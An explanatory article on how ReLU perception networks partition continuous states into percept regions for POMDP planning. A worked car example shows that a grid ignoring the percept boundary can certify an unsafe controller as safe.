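# Turning neural perception into a finite set of percepts for safe planning, and why an arbitrary grid breaks the guarantees

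## How a neural network turns continuous states into percepts

Researchers in formal verification and decision-making under uncertainty study agents, such as self-driving vehicles and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, that observe a continuous world through a trained neural network. The network assigns each situation one of finitely many labels, called percepts, and the agent chooses its actions by explicit rules, called a policy, that depend only on the percept. Researchers want to compute a policy and prove, for example, that a vehicle following it never enters an obstacle. To do so, they divide the continuous world into finitely many regions, and the proof depends on how closely the region boundaries match the places where the network's label changes.

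### The perception loop

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal model of such agents. The agent has a stored percept and a local state, which is a memory with finitely many possible values. The environment's state is a point in a continuous space, such as the position of a vehicle. In each round, the agent chooses an action that its local state and percept permit, then updates its local state, possibly at random. Meanwhile, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on its old state and the action. The agent then applies its perception function to the new environment state and stores the resulting percept for the next round.

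Percepts can represent things other than locations. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) models a vehicle at a pedestrian crossing, where the environment state contains the pedestrian's successive positions and the percept is a prediction of the pedestrian's intention. In an aircraft example from Yan and colleagues, the inputs are the relative altitude of two aircraft, one aircraft's climb rate and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The percept is one of nine advisories to the pilot, such as "do not climb". The system has nine networks and uses the previous advisory to choose between them, so the perception function can depend on the agent's local state.

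The agent has finitely many percepts and actions, but the environment has uncountably many states. A computer cannot store a separate number for each state, and an arbitrary function on a continuous space has no finite description. A planner therefore needs to group states into regions that it can treat as units. Grouping them by percept alone is not enough, because the next state depends on the vehicle's actual position. From two positions with the same percept, the same action can lead to positions with different percepts.

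### From class scores to a single label

The perception function starts from a classifier f, a network that takes a point x and returns a probability for each class in a finite set. The percept is the class with the highest probability. If several classes tie for the highest, a tie-breaking rule picks one. In the parking example below, a point on a boundary goes to the cell at the bottom left, and in the aircraft example a tie goes to the advisory with the smallest number. Ties occur on thin boundaries that a vehicle will rarely hit exactly, but a proof about every state must cover those points too, so each has to belong to a region.

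Taking the highest-scoring class discards the network's confidence, so a label chosen with 51 per cent confidence yields the same percept as one chosen with 99 per cent. The function is also deterministic, so the same combination of state and local state always produces the same percept. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive but consider it a good match for object detection and localisation.

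### One percept, several regions

A partition of a space is a finite set of regions that do not overlap and together cover the space. A refinement of a partition is a new partition made by cutting some of its regions into smaller ones. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that a function maps into it, so the preimage of a percept is the set of all states that produce that percept.

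The preimage of one percept can consist of separate pieces. Suppose that the state is a single number x and that a network has two hidden neurons, which output max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The sum of these outputs, |x|, is the score of the class "far", and the score of the class "near" is always 1. The percept is the class with the higher score, or "near" if they tie. It is therefore "far" when x < −1 or x > 1, and "near" otherwise. The two percepts divide the states into three connected regions, where "connected" means that a continuous curve within the region can join any two of its points.

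The percept partition is the coarsest partition into connected regions within which every state yields the same percept. In the example it consists of the three intervals. Yan and colleagues prove that such a smallest partition exists for their models and call it the perception FCP, for finite connected partition. Because a full state of the model includes the agent's local state, the partition also puts different local states in different regions. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024), the same group's paper on two-agent games, adds that two regions with the same percept and the same local states never share a border, because merging them would give a smaller partition. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025), which studies how networks generalise, uses the same notion to measure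 a classifier's complexity by the number of its maximally connected regions.

Whether a percept's preimage can be disconnected depends partly on the width of the network. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every class has a connected region if no hidden layer is wider than the input or than the layer before it. Their theorem also requires full-rank weight matrices and a strictly increasing activation function that takes every real value. They give counterexamples in which one extra neuron breaks the result. The parking network has two inputs and a hidden layer of 14 neurons, so its width does not rule out separate regions with the same label. For image classifiers, the evidence leans towards connected regions. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier empirical work that found this for one network trained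 on ImageNet, and *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examines a stronger property, whether a loop inside one region bounds a surface there. Findings about images with thousands of dimensions do not settle the question for a controller with two or three inputs, and a planner has to allow for separate regions in any case.

### Why the pieces are polyhedra

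Many perception networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the first layer, the points where this result equals zero form a straight line if the input has two dimensions, and a hyperplane in general. The neuron is active on one side and inactive on the other.

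Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, call the list of which neurons are active an activation pattern, and the set of inputs that share a pattern a linear region. Inside a region, each active neuron passes on its weighted sum and each inactive neuron outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one affine function, y = Tx + t. With the pattern fixed, the condition that a given neuron is active or inactive is a linear inequality in the input. The region is therefore an intersection of finitely many half-spaces, which is a convex polyhedron. In a network with several layers, a later neuron's boundary may bend where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary, because the formula for the later neuron's input changes there, but it stays straight inside each region defined by the earlier layers. *Canonical activation patterns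 and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) gives the same argument for deep networks without constant terms.

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) includes an example of a layer of three neurons whose inputs are points in the plane. Three neurons have eight conceivable activation patterns, but three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, so at least one pattern never occurs. In the survey's example, no input leaves all three neurons inactive.

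The class boundaries then divide each linear region further. Within one region, every class score is an affine function of the input, so the inputs where class i scores at least as high as class j form a half-space. Intersecting the region with these half-spaces for every other class j gives the part where class i scores highest, which is again a convex polyhedron. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which is nonlinear but preserves the order of the scores, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. A ReLU classifier therefore divides its input space into finitely many polyhedra, on each of which the percept is constant, and the preimage of each percept is a union of some of these polyhedra.

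This division is often finer than the percept partition. In the example with |x|, both neurons switch at zero, so the line has two linear regions. The class boundaries at −1 and 1 cut these into four pieces. The two middle pieces touch at zero and are both labeled "near", so the percept partition joins them into one.

The number of linear regions is finite but can be very large. By a classical formula that Serra and colleagues use, a single layer of n neurons divides the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 of them. Adding layers raises the count much faster. The survey constructs a network with one input and four neurons per layer whose output has 4 to the power L linear pieces after L layers. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) describes enumerating all the polyhedra as intractable, and existing methods search confined parts of the input space instead. The argument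 also requires piecewise linear activation functions. A network with smooth sigmoid neurons generally has curved class boundaries, which polyhedra can only approximate.

### The parking example

Yan and colleagues illustrate their model with a vehicle in a square environment, whose coordinates x and y each run from 0 to 4. The vehicle looks for one of two parking spots, and its local state records which one it currently prefers. The percepts are the 16 cells of a 4 by 4 grid. The researchers trained a network on randomly generated data to take the vehicle's coordinates directly, without a camera, and return a probability for each cell. The network has two inputs, one hidden layer of 14 ReLU neurons and 16 outputs.

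The vehicle can move one unit up, down, left or right. Moves up and down always succeed. A move left or right goes as intended with probability 0.8 and drifts diagonally upwards with probability 0.2. A fifth action, parking, is available only when the percept equals the label the network gives to the preferred spot. If the vehicle perceives itself as nearer to the other spot, it switches its preference with probability 0.5.

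A perfect localiser would round each coordinate up to the next whole number, and its percept partition would be 16 unit squares. Yan and colleagues use this rule in one version of their game. In another, they use a trained network with ten neurons, and each learned cell is a union of polygons. For the network with 14 neurons, computing the preimages exactly gave 62 polygons, each with one of the 16 labels. The formula above allows up to 106 linear regions for 14 neurons, and the 16 classes could divide each region into up to 16 parts, so 62 is far below the maximum of 1,696.

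The partition is represented by 62 polygons. The researchers' software stores regions as intersections of half-spaces, which are always convex, so a connected region with an inward corner needs more than one polygon. The coarsest percept partition of the square therefore has at least 16 regions, one for each label, and at most 62. Whatever the exact number, the network's weights determine the lines where its labels change, and training does not force these lines to match the edges of the intended grid.

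### Planning with percepts

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for every state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the parking example, a full state combines the vehicle's position, its preferred spot and its current percept.

Planning in an MDP with regions in place of states requires each region to contain states that behave alike. A preimage partition of a given partition groups states that have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each of the given partition's regions. With a perfect localiser, a step of one unit would carry each square onto a neighbouring square, so the 16 squares would be their own preimage partition, apart from points on the edges. A trained network's polygons do not line up this way, so the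 planner has to divide them further. A preimage partition exists only for models whose movements and rewards satisfy certain conditions.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not know the state. It receives an observation, here its local state and percept, and must choose the same action after any two histories that look the same to it. It can infer a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in.

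The agent updates its belief every round. It moves the probabilities forward according to the chosen action, removes every state that would not have produced the new percept, and rescales the rest to sum to one. Suppose a vehicle considers three positions equally likely, moves up, and receives the percept (2, 3). If only two of the three resulting positions lie in the preimage of (2, 3), each has probability one half. The boundary of the preimage determines which positions remain, so an error in that boundary leads to a wrong belief.

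Rewards define the agent's goal. In the parking example, the vehicle earns 1,000 in every round when it perceives itself to be at its preferred spot. The discounted reward of a run is r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward in round k, counting from 0, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller β penalizes late parking more heavily. Discounting also keeps the total finite over infinitely many rounds. With β = 0.8, a vehicle that earned 1,000 in every round forever would have a discounted reward of 5,000. Yan and colleagues note that the corresponding problem without discounting is undecidable, even for POMDPs with finitely many states.

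The value function assigns to each belief the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can obtain from it. It may vary within a region of the percept partition, even where the percept and the reward are constant, because the same actions may lead from two states in that region to places that look different.

### What counts as a guarantee

Work on these systems offers two kinds of guarantee, one of which is proved bounds on value. The algorithm of Yan and colleagues maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value of the initial belief and stops when they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. They prove that the optimal value lies between the bounds and that the resulting policy falls short of it by at most the tolerance. For a 4 by 4 parking problem with one spot, no obstacle, β = 0.8 and an initial belief spread evenly over one region, the bounds were 2047.9992 and 2048.0000.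 The upper bound equals 1,000 × 0.8⁴ / (1 − 0.8), the value of earning 1,000 in every round from the fourth move onwards.

The other kind is a proof that the system never reaches an unsafe state. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines this problem for neural controllers with a set of initial states, a time horizon and a set of unsafe states for each step. A verifier computes the set of states reachable from the initial set after one step, then after two, up to the horizon. The system is safe if none of these sets contains a state that is unsafe at that step. The exact sets are often too hard to compute, so verifiers compute larger sets that are certain to contain them. If none of the larger sets contains a state that is unsafe at that step, the system is safe.

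A bound on value does not prove that the vehicle is safe, because a large reward can offset a small chance of a collision in the expected total. Even a vehicle that is proven safe may never park.

Both kinds of guarantee hold relative to a model, which includes the rules of movement, the initial states or belief, and the perception function. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) verifies vision-based controllers using a perception surrogate, a model that replaces the real observations. The proof applies to the physical system only as far as the surrogate matches the camera's output. Even the parking example has a gap of this sort, because the reward depends on the percept. The vehicle receives the reward of 1,000 wherever the network labels its position as the parking spot, including points outside the intended cell.

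## How a grid that ignores the percept boundary yields a false guarantee

The simplest way to divide a continuous space is a regular grid. The planner chooses a cell width, runs the network once at the midpoint of each cell, and assumes that every state in the cell yields the same percept as the midpoint. This assumption fails in boundary cells, which contain states with different percepts. In a one-dimensional example, a planner using such a grid classifies an unsafe car as safe.

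### A car that stops too late

A car drives along a road from 0 to 4 and crashes if its position x reaches 4 or more. In each round it advances by 1 if it perceives "far" and stays where it is if it perceives "near". The network returns "far" for every position below 3.3 and "near" from 3.3 onwards. Nothing is random and the policy is fixed, so the starting position alone determines whether the car crashes.

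Every position below 3 is "far", so the car always reaches the last unit of the road. A car that starts at 0.5 passes through 1.5 and 2.5, perceives "near" at 3.5 and stops. A car that starts at 0.1 reaches 3.1, still perceives "far", and crashes by moving on to 4.1. In general, the car crashes exactly when the fractional part of its starting position is below 0.3, so 70 per cent of the starting points are safe.

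With grid cells of width 1, the midpoints 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are "far" and the midpoint 3.5 is "near". In this model the car moves from cell to cell until it reaches the cell from 3 to 4, where it stops, so all starting points count as safe. But at x = 3.1, where the model has the car stay put, the real network returns "far", and the car advances to 4.1 and crashes. The error comes entirely from the percept, because a step of 1 carries each cell exactly onto the next and the grid therefore represents the movement correctly.

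Narrower cells give the following results.

| Cell width | Cell containing 3.3 | Percept at its midpoint | Declared safe | Declared safe but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | near | 100% | 30% |
| 1/2 | 3 to 3.5 | far | 50% | none |
| 1/4 | 3.25 to 3.5 | near | 75% | 5% |
| 1/8 | 3.25 to 3.375 | near | 75% | 5% |
| 1/16 | 3.25 to 3.3125 | far | 68.75% | none |
| 1/32 | 3.28125 to 3.3125 | far | 68.75% | none |
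| 1/64 | 3.296875 to 3.3125 | near | 70.3125% | 0.3125% |

The model in effect moves the switch from 3.3 to an edge of the cell that contains it. If the cell's midpoint is "far", the switch moves up to the higher edge. The model then declares some safe starts unsafe, but every start it declares safe is safe. If the midpoint is "near", the switch moves down to the lower edge, and the model declares some fatal starts safe. Halving the cells from 1/2 to 1/4 therefore turns a sound verdict into a false one. With the finer grid, the model declares a start at 3.26 safe, although the car drives from there to 4.26. An engineer who halves the cells once more as a check gets 75 per cent again, and could easily mistake the agreement for convergence.

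Further halving never settles the matter. From width 1/4 onwards, the point 3.3 lies at 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 of the way through its cell, and this sequence then repeats forever. The verdict is false whenever the fraction is below one half, so two false verdicts alternate with two sound ones at every scale. A width of 1/10, by contrast, gives exactly 70 per cent, although it is coarser than 1/16, because 3.3 is then an edge of the grid. (A planner can also place edges at 3.3 and at the positions from which the car reaches it, a method that a later section explains.)

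A grid is unlikely to line up with a trained network's percept boundaries. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* notes that these boundaries are typically irregular and can be misaligned with a grid. In two dimensions, no rectangular grid has edges that follow a slanted boundary.

### What goes wrong inside a boundary cell

In the car example, the model has the car stopping everywhere in the cell between 3 and 4, but the real car advances from every position between 3 and 3.3. More planning effort cannot fix this, because the planner would only solve the wrong model more accurately.

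The algorithm of Yan and colleagues also evaluates a single state and stores the result for a whole region. This is valid because the algorithm first divides the regions until all the states in each one have the same percept, the same reward and the same stored value for what follows. Yan and colleagues write that their method depends on this property, so "arbitrary discretisation is not applicable". The remark concerns their own algorithm and does not rule out grids that allow several percepts per cell, which a later section discusses.

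A planner might instead average over the two parts of the cell. Since 30 per cent of the cell from 3 to 4 is "far", the averaged model lets the car crash from there with probability 0.3 and stay with probability 0.7. This is correct for one round if the car's position is spread evenly over the cell. However, the model does not track which part of the cell the car is in, so in the next round it applies the same probabilities to a car that has already stopped and will never move again. After ten rounds, the model puts the car's chance of survival at 0.7 to the power 10, or about 3 per cent, when the true figure is 70 per cent.

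Averaging rewards causes a similar error. Suppose a crash has a reward of −1,000, all other rewards are 0, and there is no discounting. Each state in the cell has a value of either −1,000 or 0, so no state has the average value of −300. This can happen even where the percept is constant. The whole cell from 2 to 3 is "far", but a car at 2.1 will crash and a car at 2.5 will not.

The grid also causes errors in belief updates, which should remove the states that the new percept rules out. Suppose the planner's belief is uniform over positions from 2 to 4, and the car perceives "near". The exact updated belief is uniform over positions from 3.3 to 4. With cells of width 1, the planner keeps the whole cell from 3 to 4 and so assigns 30 per cent probability to positions that the percept has ruled out. It would then calculate a 50 per cent chance of staying on the road after an extra move of half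 a unit, when the true chance is 2 in 7, or about 29 per cent.

The same cell can also make the grid drop states that are still possible. If the car perceives "far", the exact belief covers the positions from 2 to 3.3, and about 23 per cent of it lies above 3, where one more step is fatal. The grid discards the whole cell from 3 to 4 because its midpoint is "near", so the planner assigns the next step zero risk.

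### Error bounds for grids and the smoothness they assume

Control theorists have long had proofs that a fine enough grid gives nearly the right answer. The proofs assume that nearby states behave alike, usually by requiring Lipschitz continuity. A function g is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K|x − x′| for every pair of points, so K limits how steep the function can be. If every point lies within a distance h of a grid point, using the value of g at the nearest grid point gives an error of at most Kh. *Solving Factored MDPs with Continuous and Discrete Variables* (2012) states that a grid resolution of δ/K is enough to keep the error below δ.

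In a control problem, errors also accumulate over the rounds. *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1988) studies a controller whose state lies between 0 and 1. It assumes that the cost of each round and the probability density of the next state are Lipschitz continuous, and that some set of states can be reached from every state with at least a fixed probability. The error in the optimal cost at every state is then at most a constant times the cell width divided by 1 − β, where β is the discount factor. *CORL* (2012), a paper on learning in continuous spaces, restates a 1991 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis in which the permitted spacing is proportional to (1 − β)² times the tolerated error. Under that result, raising β from 0.8 to 0.99 requires a grid 400 times finer in each dimension, if the other constants stay the same.

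*Consistency of Fuzzy Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Ernst and colleagues, 2008) shows how smooth rewards and transitions lead to smooth values. When the same actions are applied to two states a distance d apart, the first rewards differ by at most Rd, where R is the Lipschitz constant of the rewards. If each move stretches distances by at most a factor L, the next rewards differ by at most RLd, which discounting by β reduces to βRLd, and so on. These differences add up to at most Rd/(1 − βL), provided that L is below 1/β. With β = 0.8, L must be below 1.25.

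The car violates this condition. Under its policy, the positions 3.29 and 3.3, which are 0.01 apart, become 4.29 and 3.3 after one round. They are then 0.99 apart, so the distance has grown by a factor of 99. For 3.299 and 3.3 the factor is 999, and it grows without limit as the two points approach each other. No finite L satisfies the condition, so the bound does not apply at any cell width.

A grid cell that crosses the percept boundary leaves a gap in the proof and also makes the planner's values wrong. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the value of a position jumps from −1,000 to 0 at 3.3. If the planner stores one number for a cell containing this jump, the best it can store is −500, which is off by 500 on both sides. Narrowing the cell around the jump does not reduce this error.

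Weaker forms of smoothness do not help either. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) derives a bound for grids of actions and notes that continuity alone does not give a Lipschitz rate. Its bounds still hold if Kh is replaced by the modulus of continuity, the largest change in the function between any two points at most h apart. For a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, the modulus falls to zero as h shrinks, though perhaps slowly, but for the car's value it never falls below 1,000.

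*Approximations and Learning for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (2023) compares two states by the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This version also covers deterministic movement, but the car's next positions from 3.29 and 3.3 are again 0.99 apart. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) requires the constraint functions to be Lipschitz as well, which rules out a constraint that counts 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

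For a fixed action, the car's movement is smooth, since "advance" always adds 1 to its position and "stay" adds nothing. But the car in the example chooses its action from the label alone, so the action changes abruptly at 3.3, where the network switches labels. The controller of Chow and Tsitsiklis measures its state exactly before it acts. With such a controller, a car at 3.1 would stay there, and the network's switch at 3.3 would not matter.

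Yan and colleagues prove that the value function is continuous in the belief, not in the position. For two beliefs b and b′ with the same percept and local state, the values differ by at most ½(U − L)∫|b − b′|, where U and L are upper and lower limits on all values. The integral measures how much the two beliefs differ in the probability of each state, regardless of how close the states are to each other. If the beliefs are spread over neighbouring intervals that do not overlap, the integral is 2, however narrow the intervals are. The bound is then U − L, the full range of possible values, so it does not justify moving probability to a nearby grid point.

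### Why more samples cannot replace smoothness

A proof in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1989) shows what the Lipschitz assumption contributes. It considers any algorithm that learns about a control problem by sampling its costs and probabilities at chosen points. After the algorithm finishes, an adversary adds or subtracts small pyramids from the probabilities, but only in cells the algorithm never sampled. The algorithm must therefore return the same answer for the original and altered problems. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a pyramid can be no higher than half the width of its cell. This limits the error the adversary can cause, and enough samples reduce it below any tolerance.

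A classifier's percept has no such limit on its slope. Suppose a planner has sampled the midpoints of the car's grid and found "near" at every one above 3.3. A second network could give the same percepts at every midpoint but return "far" on a short interval around 3.6, between two midpoints. A car that stops at 3.6 under the first network would crash under the second. No finite number of samples can rule out every such interval, although knowledge of the network's weights can.

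Buşoniu and colleagues tested the effect of a jump on a simulated servomotor with two state variables, position and velocity. In one version, the reward was a smooth function of both. In the other, they added a bonus for entering a rectangle around the target and a penalty for leaving it, chosen to keep the ranking of policies the same. They planned with 3 to 41 grid points per variable and scored all the resulting policies with the smooth reward. When they planned with the smooth reward, performance was close to optimal at 10 points per variable and changed little after that. When they planned with the jump, performance varied considerably from one grid to the next, and the variation did not shrink as the grid became finer. The experiment supports the argument only by analogy, because the jump was in the reward rather than in a percept and their method interpolates between grid points. It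 does show that a finer grid can produce a worse policy even when the jump leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Average error and worst-case error

One argument for grids is that boundary cells matter less as the cells shrink. In the car example, the model's switch is never more than half a cell width from 3.3, so the share of starting points it gets wrong is at most half the cell width. At width 1/64, the model's probability of a crash from a random start is 29.69 per cent, and the true probability is 30 per cent.

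The same holds in more dimensions if the boundary has a finite length or area. Suppose the percepts in a 4 by 4 parking area change along three horizontal and three vertical lines, none on a grid edge. With cells of width 0.1, the lines pass through 231 of the 1,600 cells, or 14 per cent of the area. With cells of width 0.01, they pass through 2,391 of 160,000, or 1.5 per cent. The finer grid has about ten times as many boundary cells, but their total area is about ten times smaller.

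As the cells shrink, the grid eventually classifies any particular start correctly, unless the start's fractional part is exactly 0.3. The classification is correct whenever half the cell width is smaller than the distance from that start to the nearest point where starts switch between safe and unsafe. *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* (2015) proves this kind of convergence at each fixed state, under its own conditions. For the car, however, no single cell width works for all starts.

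Random movement can reduce the problem further. *An Empirical Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Continuous MDPs* (2017) observes that if the costs and transition probabilities are Lipschitz continuous, one round of planning turns any bounded value function into a Lipschitz one. If the length of the car's step varied smoothly at random, the chance of landing just below 3.3 would change gradually with the position before the step, and the jumps further back along the road would become gradual too. Chow and Tsitsiklis also state, leaving the details to later work, that their assumptions can be relaxed to cover piecewise continuous densities. The jump at 3.3 itself remains, however, because the network chooses the action before the noise has any effect.

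Whether a small average error is enough depends on the guarantee. It can be enough for a guarantee on expected reward if the initial belief is spread out. *An Empirical Dynamic Programming Algorithm* gives guarantees on the average and mean squared error over the state space. If the initial belief gives no region more than c times the probability a uniform distribution would, then misjudging a fraction s of the starting states changes the estimated chance of a crash by at most cs.

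The error can be large when the belief is concentrated on a few points. Yan and colleagues ran some of their parking experiments with three equally likely initial positions. If one of these were 3.298, the grid of width 1/64 would misjudge it, and the estimated chance of a crash would be wrong by a third. An evenly spread belief can also lead to a large error if the car's movement concentrates it. For example, a controller that halved the car's distance to a target at 3.298 in every round would bring the car into the misjudged strip within twelve rounds from any starting position on the road.

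A proof that the car never crashes from any start in a given set must cover the worst case, since one misjudged start refutes it. So must a guarantee that a policy computed on the grid will perform well from every state. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) bounds the loss from using such a policy in the real system in terms of the Wasserstein distance between the real and approximate transitions. At a misjudged position, the model keeps the car in place while the real car moves by 1, or the reverse, so this distance is 1 at every cell width.

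Even a guarantee about averages needs a number for the misjudged share. For the car, the limit of half a cell width relies on knowing that the network switches percepts only once. In general, the planner needs an upper limit on the total size of the boundary cells, which the percepts at the cell midpoints do not provide.

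## The first view: take the partition from the perception function

Yan, Santos, Norman, Parker and Kwiatkowska avoid the errors of a grid by starting from the places where the network's label changes. They compute the percept partition from the network's weights, then cut its regions into smaller ones but never join regions that have different percepts. Their method requires all the states in a region to share a percept, and cutting preserves this because if every state in a region is "far", then so is every state in any piece of it. The method therefore has to compute the percept boundaries correctly only once.

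For the car in the previous section, this approach divides the road into only eight intervals. Their edges are the whole numbers, the point 3.3 where the network switches labels, and the positions 2.3, 1.3 and 0.3, from which the car arrives at 3.3. Within each interval, the starts are either all safe or all fatal, so a planner that uses these intervals gets the correct answer of 70 per cent. A planner that uses the grid of width 1/64 has 256 cells and still gets some starts wrong.

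### How the idea developed

Planners derived regions from the structure of a problem long before they had to deal with neural perception. *Dynamic Programming for Structured Continuous Markov Decision Problems* (Feng, Dearden and colleagues, 2012), a paper that dates from 2004, covers planning for a Mars rover whose state includes its remaining time and energy, both continuous. The rover earns rewards by reaching goals. A little extra energy usually doesn't let it reach another goal, so the value function has large, nearly flat plateaus separated by abrupt steps. A regular grid puts most of its cells on the plateaus.

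Feng and colleagues instead built the partition during the computation. They used dynamic programming, which finds the best value with one round to go, then with two, and so on. In their model, an action shifts the state by one of finitely many fixed amounts, and these amounts and their probabilities are the same throughout a rectangle of states. To add a round, the algorithm shifts each rectangle by each possible amount, checks which regions of the previous value function it overlaps, and cuts the original rectangle so that each piece lands in a single region after each shift. They proved that if a value function is constant on each of finitely many rectangles, it still has this form after another round is added. Their method took minutes to solve rover problems that had previously taken about a day.

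The rover in this model knows its state exactly. When an agent doesn't know its state, value is a function of its beliefs, and a planner needs a way to represent that function. Porta, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) showed in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Continuous POMDPs* that alpha-functions can do this when the state is continuous but the sets of actions and observations are finite. An alpha-function assigns to each state the expected reward of following one fixed plan from there. Its average under a belief is the plan's expected reward for that belief. The best plan's expected reward is at least as high, so this average is a lower bound on the belief's value.

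Suppose the car has one move left, a crash costs 1,000, and moving to a position between 3.3 and 4 earns 100. The car perceives "far", and it is at 3.1 with probability p and at 2.5 otherwise. The alpha-function for "advance" is −1,000 at 3.1 and 100 at 2.5, so advancing earns 100 − 1,100p on average. Staying earns 0. The value of the belief is the larger of the two, and advancing is better only if p is below 1/11. Plotted against p, the value is a convex curve made of two straight pieces. Porta and colleagues proved that the value function is always piecewise linear and convex when the numbers of actions, observations and remaining rounds are finite.

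Alpha-functions on a continuous space still need a finite description. In an earlier conference paper on robot planning, Porta, Spaan and Vlassis used sums of Gaussian bell curves. This let them compute every update exactly, although the number of curves typically grew with each update. Bell curves suit smooth sensor models, but a classifier's label changes abruptly at a boundary, and a finite sum of smooth curves can only approximate a jump. Yan and colleagues replaced the bell curves with functions that are constant on polyhedra, which can match the boundaries of a ReLU classifier exactly.

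The other ingredient is a model of neuro-symbolic agents, which perceive through a neural network and act by explicit rules. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model and applies it to aircraft collision avoidance. The percepts are vectors of real numbers, so there can be infinitely many, and the model has no probabilities. To check whether a group of agents can bring about an outcome within a fixed number of steps, the paper translates the question into a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, without partitioning the state space.

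Yan and colleagues added probabilities and rewards and limited the percepts to finitely many. Their first model, from 2022, is a game between two agents with opposite goals, both of which can base their choices on the full state. In 2023 they published the single-agent model, in which the agent sees only percepts, and a one-sided game, in which one agent sees only percepts and its opponent sees everything. In 2024 the group published a method for computing strategies for the one-sided game during play. A related paper by other researchers, *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026), also treats games with possibly infinitely many states, which it describes by logical formulas. Observations in these games give the exact values of some state variables and hide the others, so the model has no classifier and no percept boundary.

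### What the models assume

All three models rest on the same three assumptions, with small technical differences.

The perception function must have finitely many percepts and be constant on each of finitely many connected regions. A ReLU classifier with a suitable tie-breaking rule satisfies this. A network that estimates the distance to an obstacle in metres does not, because its output varies continuously. The assumption also excludes a sensor that returns different labels at random from the same state. If the error probability is fixed, a modeller can still represent such a sensor by adding a random variable with finitely many values to the environment state and letting the percept depend on it. An error probability that rises gradually with distance has no such exact representation. Yan and colleagues list probabilistic perception as future work.

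Rewards must be piecewise constant too, but their boundaries need not coincide with those of the percepts. In one version of the parking problem, the vehicle receives a penalty when its true coordinates both lie between 1 and 2, whatever the network outputs. The planner then intersects the percept partition with the reward partition. A fuel penalty proportional to speed is not piecewise constant, but a planner can round it to finitely many levels. If the rounding changes each reward by at most ε, the discounted total changes by at most ε/(1 − β). With β = 0.8, a rounding error of 2 per step can change the total by up to 10. A second version of Feng and colleagues' method handles some of these cases without rounding by allowing rewards that are linear on each rectangle. Their example is a rock photograph whose value changes with the position of the sun.

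The strongest assumption concerns movement. Every finite partition into connected regions must have a preimage partition, which groups states with equal rewards and equal chances of reaching each of the given regions, and each action must lead from a state to only finitely many next states. The parking example satisfies this assumption, at least away from the edge of the area, because every move there has one or two results with fixed probabilities.

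Continuous noise does not satisfy this condition. Suppose the car's step, instead of being exactly 1, is equally likely to be any length between 0.9 and 1.1. The probability of landing at or beyond 3.3 rises steadily from 0 at position 2.2 to one half at 2.3 and 1 at 2.4. Every position between 2.2 and 2.4 has a different probability, so no finite partition can group only positions with equal probabilities. Smooth noise of this kind, which made the error bounds for grids easier to obtain, rules out an exact treatment here. Feng and colleagues, whose model has the same restriction, recommend replacing the noise with finitely many outcomes. If the step is 0.9, 1 or 1.1 with equal probability, the planner only needs cuts at 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. Its solution is exact for a car with those three step lengths, but one still has to bound the difference between that car and the real one.

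Some noise-free movements also fail. If an action takes the car from x to x·sin(1/x), the next position changes sign infinitely often as x approaches 0, so the states that lead to a positive position form infinitely many separate intervals. Engineers rarely meet such functions, but the software has a more practical limit because it stores regions as polyhedra. The preimage of a polyhedron consists of polyhedra if the movement is piecewise linear. In the aircraft example, once the pilot has picked an acceleration, the next altitude difference is a linear function of the current altitude difference and climb rate, so the regions keep straight edges. But a vehicle that moves one unit forward with heading θ adds cos θ to its x-coordinate, so the states from which it reaches the line x = 3 form the curve x + cos θ = 3. Yan and colleagues note that HorizontalCAS, a related system that avoids collisions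 by turning, would destroy their finite representation for this reason. The preimage partition may still exist, but their polyhedra cannot describe it.

### Why one update keeps the functions piecewise constant

A Bellman update turns the values for n remaining rounds into the values for n + 1. Yan and colleagues prove that if the value function for n rounds is the maximum of finitely many alpha-functions, each constant on the regions of some finite partition, then the updated value function has the same form. This property, called closure, means that a computer can repeat the update any number of times and the result will always have a form it can store.

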